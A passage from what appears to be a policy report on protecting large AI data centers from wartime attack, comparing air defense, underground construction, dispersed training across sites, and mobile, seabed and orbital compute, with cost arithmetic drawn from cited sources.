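A flight restriction will not stop an attacker, but it would let guards treat any drone overhead as suspicious. Russia has gone further with an August 2026 decree that allows the government to take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some Russian data centers have begun to shield their outdoor equipment.

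### Drones and missiles from a hostile state

A state can send hundreds of long-range drones, as Iran did, along with missiles that carry much larger warheads. Philip Wray, an insurance executive, told CNN that data centers were essentially giant warehouses and that owners could do little to harden them against bombs and drones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. It gives no calculation or source. The claim is too strong if it means that such missiles cannot be intercepted, since Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, which Russia calls hypersonic, with a Patriot battery in 2023.

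Even a good defense can fail to protect a campus. If it has a 90 percent chance of stopping each missile and the attacker fires 20, the chance of stopping them all is 0.9^20, or 12 percent. On average, two get through. Military bases have the same problem. According to an Associated Press count in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment through August. The count includes only strikes that did damage, so it doesn't measure how many weapons the defenders stopped.

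### What a drone raid would cost each side

Air defense can be worth its price even when it lets some weapons through. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a one-gigawatt campus costs $38 billion. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, used a range of $50 to $75 billion in May 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The example below uses Epoch AI's lower figure and assumes that an attacker sends 200 drones at $50,000 each. It also assumes that the defender fires one interceptor at each drone and stops 95 percent of them, and that each drone that gets through destroys $100 million of equipment.

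The drone price and the $4 million interceptor price are assumptions, close to common estimates for Iran's Shahed drones and American Patriot missiles. The damage per drone is only a guess.

| | No defense | $4 million interceptors | $50,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that get through | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's spending | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Equipment destroyed | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
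| Defender's spending on interceptors | $0 | $800 million | $10 million |
| Defender's loss per $1 the attacker spends | $2,000 | $180 | $101 |

Firing a $4 million interceptor saves $95 million of equipment on average, so it is worth the cost even though the defender spends 80 times as much as the attacker.

The supply of interceptors is a bigger problem. Firing one at each of the 1,789 drones that the UAE engaged by March 23 would have cost about $7.2 billion and used up a stock that takes a long time to replace. Cities and military bases would also need the same missiles. Cheaper interceptors would help most, and the defense bill includes a pilot program for them as part of a push for low-cost munitions, according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

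Limited supply also strengthens the case for a single campus. Suppose the owner splits the same equipment and the same 200 interceptors equally among ten sites. The attacker can send 57 drones to one site. The site's 20 interceptors stop 19 of them, and the other 38 destroy the whole site, worth $3.8 billion. With 200 drones, the attacker can destroy three sites and damage a fourth, causing about $12.4 billion in losses. The same raid on the single campus causes $1 billion in losses.

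However, this counts only destroyed equipment. Ten hits on the single campus might also cut its power or cooling and stop the 97 percent of its chips that survived. At least six of the ten sites would still be working after the raid on them. Concentration therefore protects the chips better if air defense works well, but dispersal is more likely to keep some of them running.

### Burying a campus

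An owner who doesn't trust air defense could build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that cooling would be difficult, that adding many more chips later would be nearly impossible, and that insiders and hackers could still get in. A rival could also sabotage the project during construction or threaten something else the owner values. The paper includes no engineering study to support its time and cost estimates, and there is little independent evidence.

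Burial works at a small scale. Oracle opened a data center in 2021 about 50 meters below a Jerusalem technology park, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Oracle says the facility can withstand a direct rocket hit, according to Israel Hayom's *Underground, but in the cloud* (2021). Baxtel's *Techtonic planning 16MW underground data center* describes another underground site, which the Israeli company Techtonic designed to survive a direct hit by a long-range missile. But that site's capacity is only 16 megawatts, and Colossus 2 has nearly 80 times as much.

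The only independent price comes from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. Hall told Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that a new underground data center hardened against nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. Techtonic's design has about 10,000 square feet per megawatt. Combining the two gives

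10,000 × $2,000 = $20 million per megawatt

or $20 billion per gigawatt, compared with $10.7 billion above ground. Burial would thus raise the price of a one-gigawatt campus from $38 billion to about $47 billion. A five-gigawatt project would cost roughly $235 billion, which matches the paper's "several hundreds of billions," but about $190 billion of that would be the price of an ordinary project of the same size.

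The true cost could be much higher. Hall sells bunkers and has a reason to make them sound affordable, and nobody has removed a gigawatt of heat from deep underground. Some of the cooling equipment would also have to stay on the surface, where an attacker could hit it.

Delay is probably the stronger objection. The German aircraft plants are an old precedent, but they support the paper's time estimate, since the underground plant at Kematen took more than five times as long to build as the forest plant at Gauting. If an ordinary campus takes two years to build, burying it would add four to eight years. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. For a gigawatt campus, that would be about $5 billion per year of delay, or $20 billion to $40 billion in total, well above the extra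 cost of construction.

A buried campus planned as the world's largest would also be ordinary by the time it opened, and its owner could not easily expand it. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months, a rate that would multiply it by 28 in four years. Even if growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the record would quadruple in that time.

### Nuclear weapons

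Hardening did not keep missile silos safe from accurate nuclear warheads, and a gigawatt campus is a far larger and softer target. Deep tunnels might save some of the chips, but a nuclear explosion would destroy the power lines and cooling equipment above them. Against a nuclear attack, protection comes almost entirely from the threat of retaliation.

A small reserve for urgent wartime work is more practical to bury. At roughly 130 kilowatts per rack of 72 GPUs, a 16-megawatt bunker could hold about a hundred racks, enough for a hundred copies of the 4-terabyte model described earlier. A few thousand copies would take dozens of these bunkers.

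### Power, water and fiber outside the fence

Even a perfect fortress would stop working if an attacker cut off its supplies. Suppose that in a war the buildings have a 90 percent chance of surviving, and the outside power, water and fiber each have an independent 80 percent chance. The campus keeps working only if all four survive:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 46 percent

Making the buildings indestructible would raise this to only 51 percent. Making the power supply fully secure would raise it to 58 percent.

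Some of these supplies depend on organizations with little money for security. Large data centers can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to the American Security Project. The water often comes from small utilities with few IT staff and outdated control software. Concrete and interceptors can't keep hackers out of those utilities' systems. Hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the systems of one small Massachusetts power and water utility.

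Owners can reduce their dependence on outside utilities. Bloomberg Government reports that some are building their own substations, and a campus that recirculates its cooling water needs far less water from outside. A private gas plant, like the one at Colossus 2, reduces reliance on the electric grid but still needs fuel. Losing the fiber connection would harm inference more than training, because a training run on one campus can continue without a connection to customers.

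### Critical-infrastructure status

The US government recognizes 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and assigns agencies to help protect them. Data centers fall under several of these sectors but don't have their own. In June 2026 the American Security Project proposed making AI data centers the seventeenth sector. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate the whole AI sector, including models and chips, as critical infrastructure.

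Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give companies access to threat intelligence, help after an attack and other federal services, often free of charge, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. It would not by itself let them shoot down drones or provide air defense. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop he expects agencies to fight over which one would lead.

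The government might not need a new critical infrastructure sector, because a program called ANCHOR-CI, introduced in July, lets the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) add individual companies to existing ones. The agency is also shifting its attention from whole sectors to "crown jewels," the assets that enemies are most likely to attack, according to GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. A few very large campuses would fit that description well.

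Industry groups were still lobbying for the designation in November. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, objects that the groups also want AI companies and federal police to exchange more information about American citizens, many of whom oppose data centers.

The sums under discussion are suited to guards and cybersecurity rather than wartime defense. The American Security Project calls for an extra $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030, citing only a commercial guide to data center prices for that figure. At $4 million each, 500 interceptors would use up the whole amount, leaving nothing for launchers or radar.

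## Can frontier training and inference be spread over many sites?

Inference already runs at many sites, and a company can train one model across campuses hundreds of miles apart if it pays for very fast links between them. Newer training methods need much less bandwidth, but developers have tested them mostly on models far smaller than the best current ones. A frontier developer that dispersed today would therefore still need several large campuses for training, each worth billions of dollars, and could use much smaller sites only for inference.

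### Why training keeps its chips together

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so each needs a group of them. AMD's *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Execution with FarSkip-Collective Models* explains that the GPUs in a group must keep exchanging data, both to train the model and to run it. Training also requires an exchange between groups. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each group has a copy of the model and processes a different part of a large batch of text. It calculates a gradient, a list of how much to adjust every weight. The groups then average their gradients, and none can start the next batch until this is done.

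A gradient is about as large as the model. At 2 bytes per weight, the gradient for the 2-trillion-weight model described earlier takes up 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits. A link of 10 gigabits per second would take 53 minutes to carry it. If the chips took five seconds to process each batch and then waited for the transfer, they would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

The chips also have to wait when one of them fails. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the Prometheus campus in Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings work as a single machine. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a problem on one host computer can slow or stop an entire job. It recorded one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 28 minutes.

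### Fast links between distant campuses

Light travels 1,000 kilometers through fiber in about 5 milliseconds, so distance alone adds little to a five-second training step. Bandwidth is the harder requirement, but a rich company can buy it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The sites, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, would train a model with 72 trillion weights.

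Each exchange would have to finish in a quarter of a second to keep training from slowing by more than 5 percent. That would require 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. But Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

Real networks may slow training more than this. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) found in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* that long-distance traffic can cause congestion when it meets local traffic at its destination. The congestion signal reaches the senders too late for them to slow down, so data is lost. Storing the overflow near its destination shortened training steps by up to 14 percent, so untreated congestion could take up far more time than Epoch AI's 5 percent.

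Of the publicly known efforts to link distant sites, Microsoft's has gone furthest. It has connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* TechInformed reports that the company added 120,000 miles of fiber to its AI network in a year. A Microsoft executive quoted in *Multicluster training* put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. The 2-trillion-weight model would need 128 terabits per second to finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, so the link would be fast enough if about a third of that capacity were available between the two campuses.

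Smaller customers can now buy something similar. In October 2026, WhiteFiber began selling access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart that work as one cluster, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). The link has a capacity of 136 terabits per second, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) by WEKA, one of the suppliers.

Fast links do not by themselves make a training run more likely to survive. In ordinary data parallelism each site waits for all the others, so losing one stops the whole run until engineers restart it without that site.

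### Methods that synchronize less often

Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method in 2023 called DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains alone for a set number of steps, sometimes as many as 500.
3. It sends out the difference between its old weights and its new ones.
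4. Software averages the differences from all the sites and uses the result to update the shared model. It also carries over part of the previous updates, which works better than simple averaging.
5. Every site continues from the updated model.

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but still sends it all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep training. The table applies this to the 2-trillion-weight model, assuming five-second steps and no compression.

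| How often the sites exchange updates | Time to send them | Bandwidth needed (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, pausing for 5 percent of the step | 0.25 seconds | 128,000 |
| Every 24 steps, in the background | 2 minutes | 267 |
| Every 500 steps, in the background | 42 minutes | 13 |

Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes that wait, which makes it the version most relevant to surviving an attack. A central program called the syncer merges the updates from whichever sites have reported and ignores the others. A site that returns after a long outage copies the current state from another site and resumes training.

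In the simulation of 2.4 million chips mentioned earlier, dividing the run among eight such groups raised the share of the cluster doing useful work from 40 to 80 percent. Training also continued when Google's engineers removed entire groups from test runs (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

The same method could help a developer replace a lost campus with borrowed chips. In one experiment with a small model, the engineers started with four groups and increased the number to 16 for part of the run. Training finished in 62 percent of the usual time, with no clear loss of accuracy. They also combined two generations of Google's chips in one run, which is relevant because a developer would probably have to use whatever chips it could find after an attack.

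The syncer is a new weak point, since no site can share its progress without it. But it runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power than the sites do, so the owner could cheaply keep a spare somewhere else.

### How much low-communication training costs

Sources disagree on how much dispersed training worsens models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the compute. Google found almost no penalty with eight groups. Its models averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

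The measure may explain part of the difference, since benchmark scores may not reflect a small decline in how well a model predicts text. Google also reports that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but the largest model it compared had 9 billion weights. *DiLoCoX* (2025) is meant for models with more than 100 billion weights, which is far below 2 trillion.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a less favorable result from training one small model on three supercomputers that synchronized every 1,000 steps. Communication took only 6 percent of the time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site. Sites dropped out four times, and the system handled this without losing any training data or using any twice.

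For a frontier model, the penalty could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third of the compute. At $38 billion per gigawatt of training capacity, a third would be worth about $12.7 billion, about 30 times the price of Epoch AI's whole fiber network. A wealthy developer would therefore do better to buy fast links and keep the low-communication method as a backup in case it lost a site or a cable.

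### The largest runs across several sites

Companies have trained frontier models at more than one site for years, but they publish few details.

| Company run | Weights | Sites | Loss from separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first Gemini, 2023 | Not public | Several, spacing not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 2025 | Not public | Several, spacing not public | Not public |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 test, 2025 | 340 billion | Two, about 1,000 km apart | Less than 4 percent of speed |
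| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo run, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | Little or none in accuracy |

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google never said how many sites trained the first Gemini or how far apart they were. The sites may have been close together. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 as a model one company trained at many locations.

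The Nvidia result reported in Aigazine's *Decentralized AI Training* is the best public evidence that conventional training works over a long distance, though it involved only two data centers. The Google run used links of just 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from existing networks, and was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same kind of connection.

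Developers still seem to prefer one campus when they can get enough power there. Meta used a single campus for Muse Wonder in 2026. Microsoft describes its network of sites as supporting one job, but a company's description of its own product does not show how well a frontier run performs across 700 miles.

Separate open projects train models over the public internet, using chips from many owners. By the end of 2025, the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model. Contributors to INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion weights, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, or 16 percent of the total time. Consilience had 40 billion weights, and Covenant72B, with 72 billion, was still in training in December 2025.

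Slow connections are the main technical problem for these projects. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) found that one method ran more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit links than inside a data center, although compression recovered most of the lost speed. *Agora* (2026) calculates that the problem eases as models grow, because computation increases faster than communication.

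Epoch AI is more doubtful that the projects can gather enough chips. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the training speed of Microsoft's Atlanta campus, so a government that lost its big campuses could not count on volunteers to replace them.

### Why inference is easier to spread

An inference site could be as small as a room, because each site can answer requests with its own copy of the model, and one rack of 72 GPUs can hold the 2-trillion-weight model. NVIDIA (2026) has shown how to run what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark desktop computers. Together the eight have about 1 terabyte of memory, so they could hold the 2-trillion-weight model only with heavy compression, and they would serve very few users.

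Splitting a single request between sites is much harder. A model first reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, then uses them to write the answer one token at a time. If different data centers do the reading and the writing, the stored results must be sent between them. *PDD* (2026) describes a case that needs more than 180 gigabits per second, while affordable links provide 10 to 100. Some newer models store much less and can use ordinary links, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). Keeping a full copy of the model at every site avoids the problem.

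Brookings points out that training can go almost anywhere, but inference benefits from being near its users. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel to a site 4,000 kilometers away and back. That delay hardly matters to someone waiting half a minute for an AI agent to finish a task, but it could matter for a voice conversation or controlling a robot. Governments could therefore put much of their emergency inference far from the fighting, as long as the cables still worked.

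Some training work is also easy to disperse because it consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the weights to favor the better ones. The attempts can run anywhere and can use slightly outdated weights, so the sites don't have to stay synchronized. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model trained this way over the internet, the machines that made the attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights.

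New weights still have to reach the distant sites. In a test described in *TensorHub* (2026), each GPU in a second data center waited 7.8 seconds when all of them downloaded the weights separately. When one pair downloaded the weights and passed them on locally, that pair waited 2.5 seconds and the others hardly waited at all. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a mix of such workloads, which the company can assign to different sites over its network. As reinforcement learning and synthetic data production grow, a smaller share of the work needs one huge campus.

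### How much an attack would remove

If a developer divides its compute equally among *n* sites and an attacker destroys *k* of them, the loss is

share lost = *k* / *n*

Two successful strikes remove 50 percent of a four-site network, 20 percent of a ten-site network and 5 percent of a forty-site network. But more strikes may succeed as the number of sites grows, because the same air defenses spread over more sites protect each one less.

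The formula also fails when sites share a dependency. If five of the ten sites use one electric grid, a single successful attack on that grid removes half the capacity. If one control system runs all ten, its failure could stop them all. Such dependencies may be common. *Multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper that describes large jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid," and WhiteFiber's two sites depend on fiber from one provider, Zayo.

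A shared failure usually affects more sites for less time. Suppose two destroyed sites out of ten take a year to replace, a grid failure stops five for two weeks, and a software failure stops all ten for three days. The losses are:

- destroyed sites: 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 capacity-months
- grid failure: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 capacity-months
- software failure: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 capacity-months

An attacker who wanted to slow a rival's research would prefer to destroy the sites, but one who wanted to deny AI services during the first days of a war might gain more from the software failure. If the grid stayed down for five months, the loss would be greater than that from destroying the two sites.

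Training depends on the size of the surviving sites as well as their combined capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta campus alone could train 23 models a month on the scale of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. One surviving campus could therefore support much research and train respectable models, but it could not keep up with a rival that still had ten such campuses.

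### What dispersal costs

Fiber is one of the smaller expenses. Epoch AI lists others that are harder to price: more complicated software, separate permits in many jurisdictions, and finding skilled workers in each place. Each site also needs its own fence, gates and guards. German aircraft makers ran into similar problems when they scattered their factories.

More sites also mean more copies of the model weights for thieves to steal. If each site has an independent 2 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites is 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10). Unlike destruction, theft leaves the owner with the model but also gives it to a rival. A developer worried mainly about theft might reasonably choose fewer sites than one worried about missile strikes.

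Spare capacity costs money too. If all ten sites are fully busy, losing two stops a fifth of the work. To avoid interruption, the owner would have to leave a fifth of its chips idle, worth $7.6 billion per gigawatt. A developer can avoid most of this expense by using the spare chips for research it is willing to postpone.

The main commercial reason to disperse is power supply. Utilities are often reluctant to promise several gigawatts to one customer in one place, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts can take over 55 months. Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses as large as they can, and to spread a training run over several sites only when they run out of power. Above 10 gigawatts in total, it expects networks of sites that each use between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. An attacker would then have more sites to hit, but some of them would be larger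 than any campus operating today.

### Digital strategic depth and data embassies

Strategic depth traditionally means having enough territory to lose some of it and keep fighting. Herzinger (2026) applies the idea to computing in *Gathering Clouds*. "Digital strategic depth" is a state's ability to keep its government, economy and armed forces working when an enemy damages its digital infrastructure. Herzinger recommends spreading data and computing across regions and countries, making software easy to move between them, and avoiding dependence on any one supplier.

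Herzinger works for Microsoft, which sells this kind of service, and discloses the conflict of interest. Independent evidence also supports the idea. Ukraine kept its data and important military software on cloud systems abroad, where Russian missiles could not easily reach them. Accidental fires at South Korean data centers in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services.

The Pentagon's planned Unified Cloud Marketplace sets a useful minimum standard by requiring participating cloud companies to have data centers at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses meet the distance rule, but Google's Omaha-area sites and WhiteFiber's pair do not.

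Herzinger argues that the approach worked in the Gulf because cloud companies moved customers' work out of the region. That did not help customers who had kept their data only in Bahrain, and a frontier developer would struggle to find enough computing capacity elsewhere for a large training run.

A related idea for governments is the data embassy, a data center in a friendly country that holds another state's records under legal protections similar to those of an embassy. Estonia agreed to set one up in Luxembourg in 2017. A Rest of World article, discussed in *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, says the war with Iran has revived interest in data embassies and in smaller data centers generally. In the article, Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger of the University of Oxford says that many small centers with scattered backups are more resilient but cost more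 and are harder to keep up to date.

Copies of model weights are easier to keep current than copies of tax or land records, because a finished model does not change every day. A government could store its models in an embassy of this kind, along with a few racks of chips for urgent work. The host country would still control the electricity and the cables, and Brookings warns that dependence on foreign sites can give the host political leverage. An enemy might also attack the embassy despite the risk of bringing the host into the war, a risk Iran took in the Gulf.

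## Can compute be made mobile, or placed at sea or in orbit?

Mobile and remote data centers can protect small amounts of compute today, but none could support a frontier training run. The best-documented examples in containers, on the water, on the seabed and in orbit draw at most a few megawatts each, compared with 1,246 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2. An attacker could also know where to find some of them. A barge may never leave its dock, and a satellite moves at more than seven kilometers a second but follows a path that other countries can predict.

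The table compares the four forms. The power figures for containers and ships are rough estimates.

| | Containers and trucks | Ships and barges | Seabed | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power available | About 1 megawatt each | Perhaps 50 megawatts from a large ship's engines | Plenty, by cable from shore | Up to 150 kilowatts per planned satellite |
| Scale by late 2026 | Single units in military use | About 7 megawatts on one barge | 2.3 megawatts off Shanghai | About a dozen small satellites |
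| Repair | Easy | Fairly easy | Crews must raise the whole capsule | None |
| Communications | Fiber when parked, otherwise satellite | Fiber at a dock, satellite at sea | Fiber | Lasers and radio |
| Finding it | Hard when switched off | Fairly easy | Hard once it is running | Easy |
| Destroying it | Easy once found | Easy once found | Hard from the air, but its cable is exposed | Expensive one satellite at a time |

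### Containers and trucks

A containerized data center is a shipping container fitted with server racks and cooling equipment. A truck, ship or cargo plane can carry it. Armada, a San Francisco company, sells one called the Galleon. Armada's chief executive, Dan Wright, told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States should "stockpile AI in a box" around the world, as it stockpiles tanks and missiles. The US Navy tested a Galleon in a 2025 exercise, and one has worked as an intelligence server aboard a warship.

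Armed forces want computers close to the fighting partly to save time. Tyler Sweatt, an Army veteran who now runs a software company, described sensors that arrived at an outpost in Afghanistan in 2006. Their data went to the United States for analysis, and the warning of an attack reached the outpost about a day and a half after the gunfight.

Armada, which sells the Galleon, also claims that the unit can trigger counter-drone equipment, or send its data to another unit and then erase its own copy. The Navy's test is evidence that the Galleon works at sea, but not that it would survive an attack.

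A large container could hold about eight racks of 72 GPUs. At 130 kilowatts per rack, it would need about a megawatt, so matching a gigawatt campus would take nearly 1,000 containers. A one-megawatt diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons an hour, or 1,700 gallons a day. The whole fleet would burn 1.7 million gallons a day, enough to fill almost 190 large tank trucks. Grid power would eliminate the need for diesel, but the containers would have to stay near substations. Bitcoin miners already run fixed sites with hundreds of containers this way.

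A mobile unit also loses computing time when it moves. If it spends four hours a day packing up, driving and setting up again, it loses a sixth of its output. Iraq's Scud crews faced a similar trade-off in 1991, launching fewer missiles because they had to keep hiding.

Inference needs little communications bandwidth. A rack that generates 100,000 tokens a second produces only about 3 megabits of text per second, which a satellite link can easily carry. Sending the 4-terabyte model described earlier over a 100-megabit-per-second link would take almost four days, so each unit should carry its weights from the start. An enemy who captured the truck might then also capture the model. A system that automatically erased the weights would be valuable if it worked.

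A parked container looks like millions of other shipping containers, but once running it gives off a megawatt of heat, and its generator and radio signals may also reveal it. Its thin steel walls provide little protection. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, it would hold about $38 million of equipment, so a single $50,000 drone could destroy equipment worth 760 times its own price. The owner would lose only one megawatt of capacity, but could not count on any one container surviving after an enemy found it.

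### Ships and barges

A large ship can supply far more power than a truck. The engines of the biggest container ships produce more than 60 megawatts. If a ship used 50 megawatts for computing, it would burn roughly 240 tons of fuel a day, so 10,000 tons would last about six weeks. Twenty such ships would match the power of a gigawatt campus.

The working examples so far are much smaller and mostly stay in port. In 2021 Nautilus Data Technologies opened a data center of about 7 megawatts on a barge in Stockton, California. The barge sits at a dock and gets its electricity from shore, so it is about as easy to attack as a building on the waterfront. The Navy's Galleon went to sea, but it was one container on a ship built for other purposes.

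Several companies have proposed putting more compute at sea. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and its partner Kinetics announced plans in 2025 to convert a ship into a data center of 20 to 73 megawatts, which would open in 2027. NetworkOcean, a start-up, has advertised barges of more than 200 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that NetworkOcean had not yet deployed even its half-megawatt test capsule in San Francisco Bay, where two California agencies had flagged missing permits. The company also claims to have reserved 2,048 H100s, which would need about 3 megawatts, less than 2% of the capacity it has advertised.

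A ship away from port would depend on satellite links. At 500 megabits per second, sending one full set of updates for the 2-trillion-weight model would take nearly 18 hours. Several ships could still answer users' requests, but they couldn't train a model of that size together without much faster links or heavy compression. A 50-megawatt ship could train a model on its own, with about 4 percent of Colossus 2's power.

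A ship traveling at 20 knots covers almost 900 kilometers a day, so an attacker needs recent information about its location. But radar satellites and patrol aircraft can find large ships, and modern antiship missiles can home in on them. In 2022 Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with two missiles despite the ship's air defenses. A 50-megawatt data ship would carry about $1.9 billion of equipment, not far below the price of an American destroyer, and would need an escort to be protected as well as a destroyer is.

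Deterrence may also be weaker at sea, because an attack on an American ship in international waters would probably be less likely to start a major war than a missile strike on Indiana. A submarine would be much harder to find than a ship, but it hides by staying submerged and quiet, which is difficult for a data center that has to keep exchanging data with its users.

### The seabed

An underwater data center is a sealed steel capsule that a crane lowers to the seabed. A cable from shore carries electricity and data. Cold seawater removes the heat, either through heat exchangers behind the racks or through the walls of a capsule filled with a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. Such a capsule isn't mobile, but the water hides it and protects it from drones.

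Microsoft tested underwater data centers in Project Natick. It put a single rack on the seabed off California for a few months in 2015, then sank a capsule with 864 servers in 36 meters of water off Orkney, Scotland, from June 2018 to July 2020. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The dry nitrogen inside the capsule prevented corrosion, and no technicians were there to bump equipment or pull the wrong cable. But Natick used ordinary processors, and the capsule drew only 240 kilowatts, less than two modern 72-GPU racks draw. Microsoft discontinued the project in 2024. Many observers suggested that sealed hardware was too hard to service and upgrade, although the project's leader had earlier dismissed that concern.

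The Chinese company Highlander now runs the only commercial underwater data centers. By early 2025 it had two capsules off the island of Hainan, each with about 400 servers, and it aims for 100 capsules. A second site, off Shanghai, started operating in May 2026 and gets more than 95 percent of its power from an offshore wind farm. The 24-megawatt capacity given in China Money Network's *China’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacenter Revolutionizes Energy Efficiency* (2026) is for the finished project. According to Teague and colleagues, the first phase was using 2.3 megawatts in May, and part of the structure is above water. At that power, its 192 racks would average about 12 kilowatts each, which suggests that they aren't densely packed with frontier AI chips.

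Teague and colleagues also examined whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They estimated that this would take 150 to 200 megawatts, well within what existing submarine cables can carry, and expected cooling to be easier than on land. At 2 megawatts per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules and cover 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Networking is harder. One published design for just 8,192 GPUs uses 292 large switches, which route data between chips. Copper cables between racks work only up to about 3 meters, and cheaper optical cables reach about 50 meters, so engineers would have to pack the equipment tightly and run precise connections between capsules. The paper describes this as expensive but solvable for a determined state.

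The hardest problem is maintenance. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip cluster would have about 47 a day. Engineers can fix many of these problems with software, but others require someone to unplug a part or clean a fiber connection. If one in ten required hands-on work, crews would have to raise about five underwater capsules a day. If the cluster were split into 100 capsules, each would come up roughly every 20 days, taking its 1,000 GPUs out of the training run.

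A state could avoid some of this work by installing many spare chips and connections. Teague and colleagues conclude that such a project would make sense only for a rich state that cared more about hiding its compute than about cost or speed. Upgrades would also be difficult, because a new generation of GPUs comes out every 12 to 18 months and a sealed capsule is supposed to stay down for three to five years. Building and servicing the cluster would make it harder to hide, because satellites are more likely to detect the ships involved than the capsules themselves.

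The sea offers less protection against sabotage than against air attack. In 2022, explosions broke the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic, in deeper water than any of these data centers, and investigators struggled to establish who was responsible. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. The capsules also depend on a cable from shore, so an attack on the cable or its power supply can shut down all the chips without touching them.

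### Orbit

Companies want to put data centers in orbit mainly for the sunlight. A satellite in a "dawn-dusk" orbit stays close to the line between day and night, so the sun almost never sets on it. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

The planned orbital data centers are far larger than anything flown so far. Most of the planned numbers in the table come from *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), a review for the Secure World Foundation, which works on space safety.

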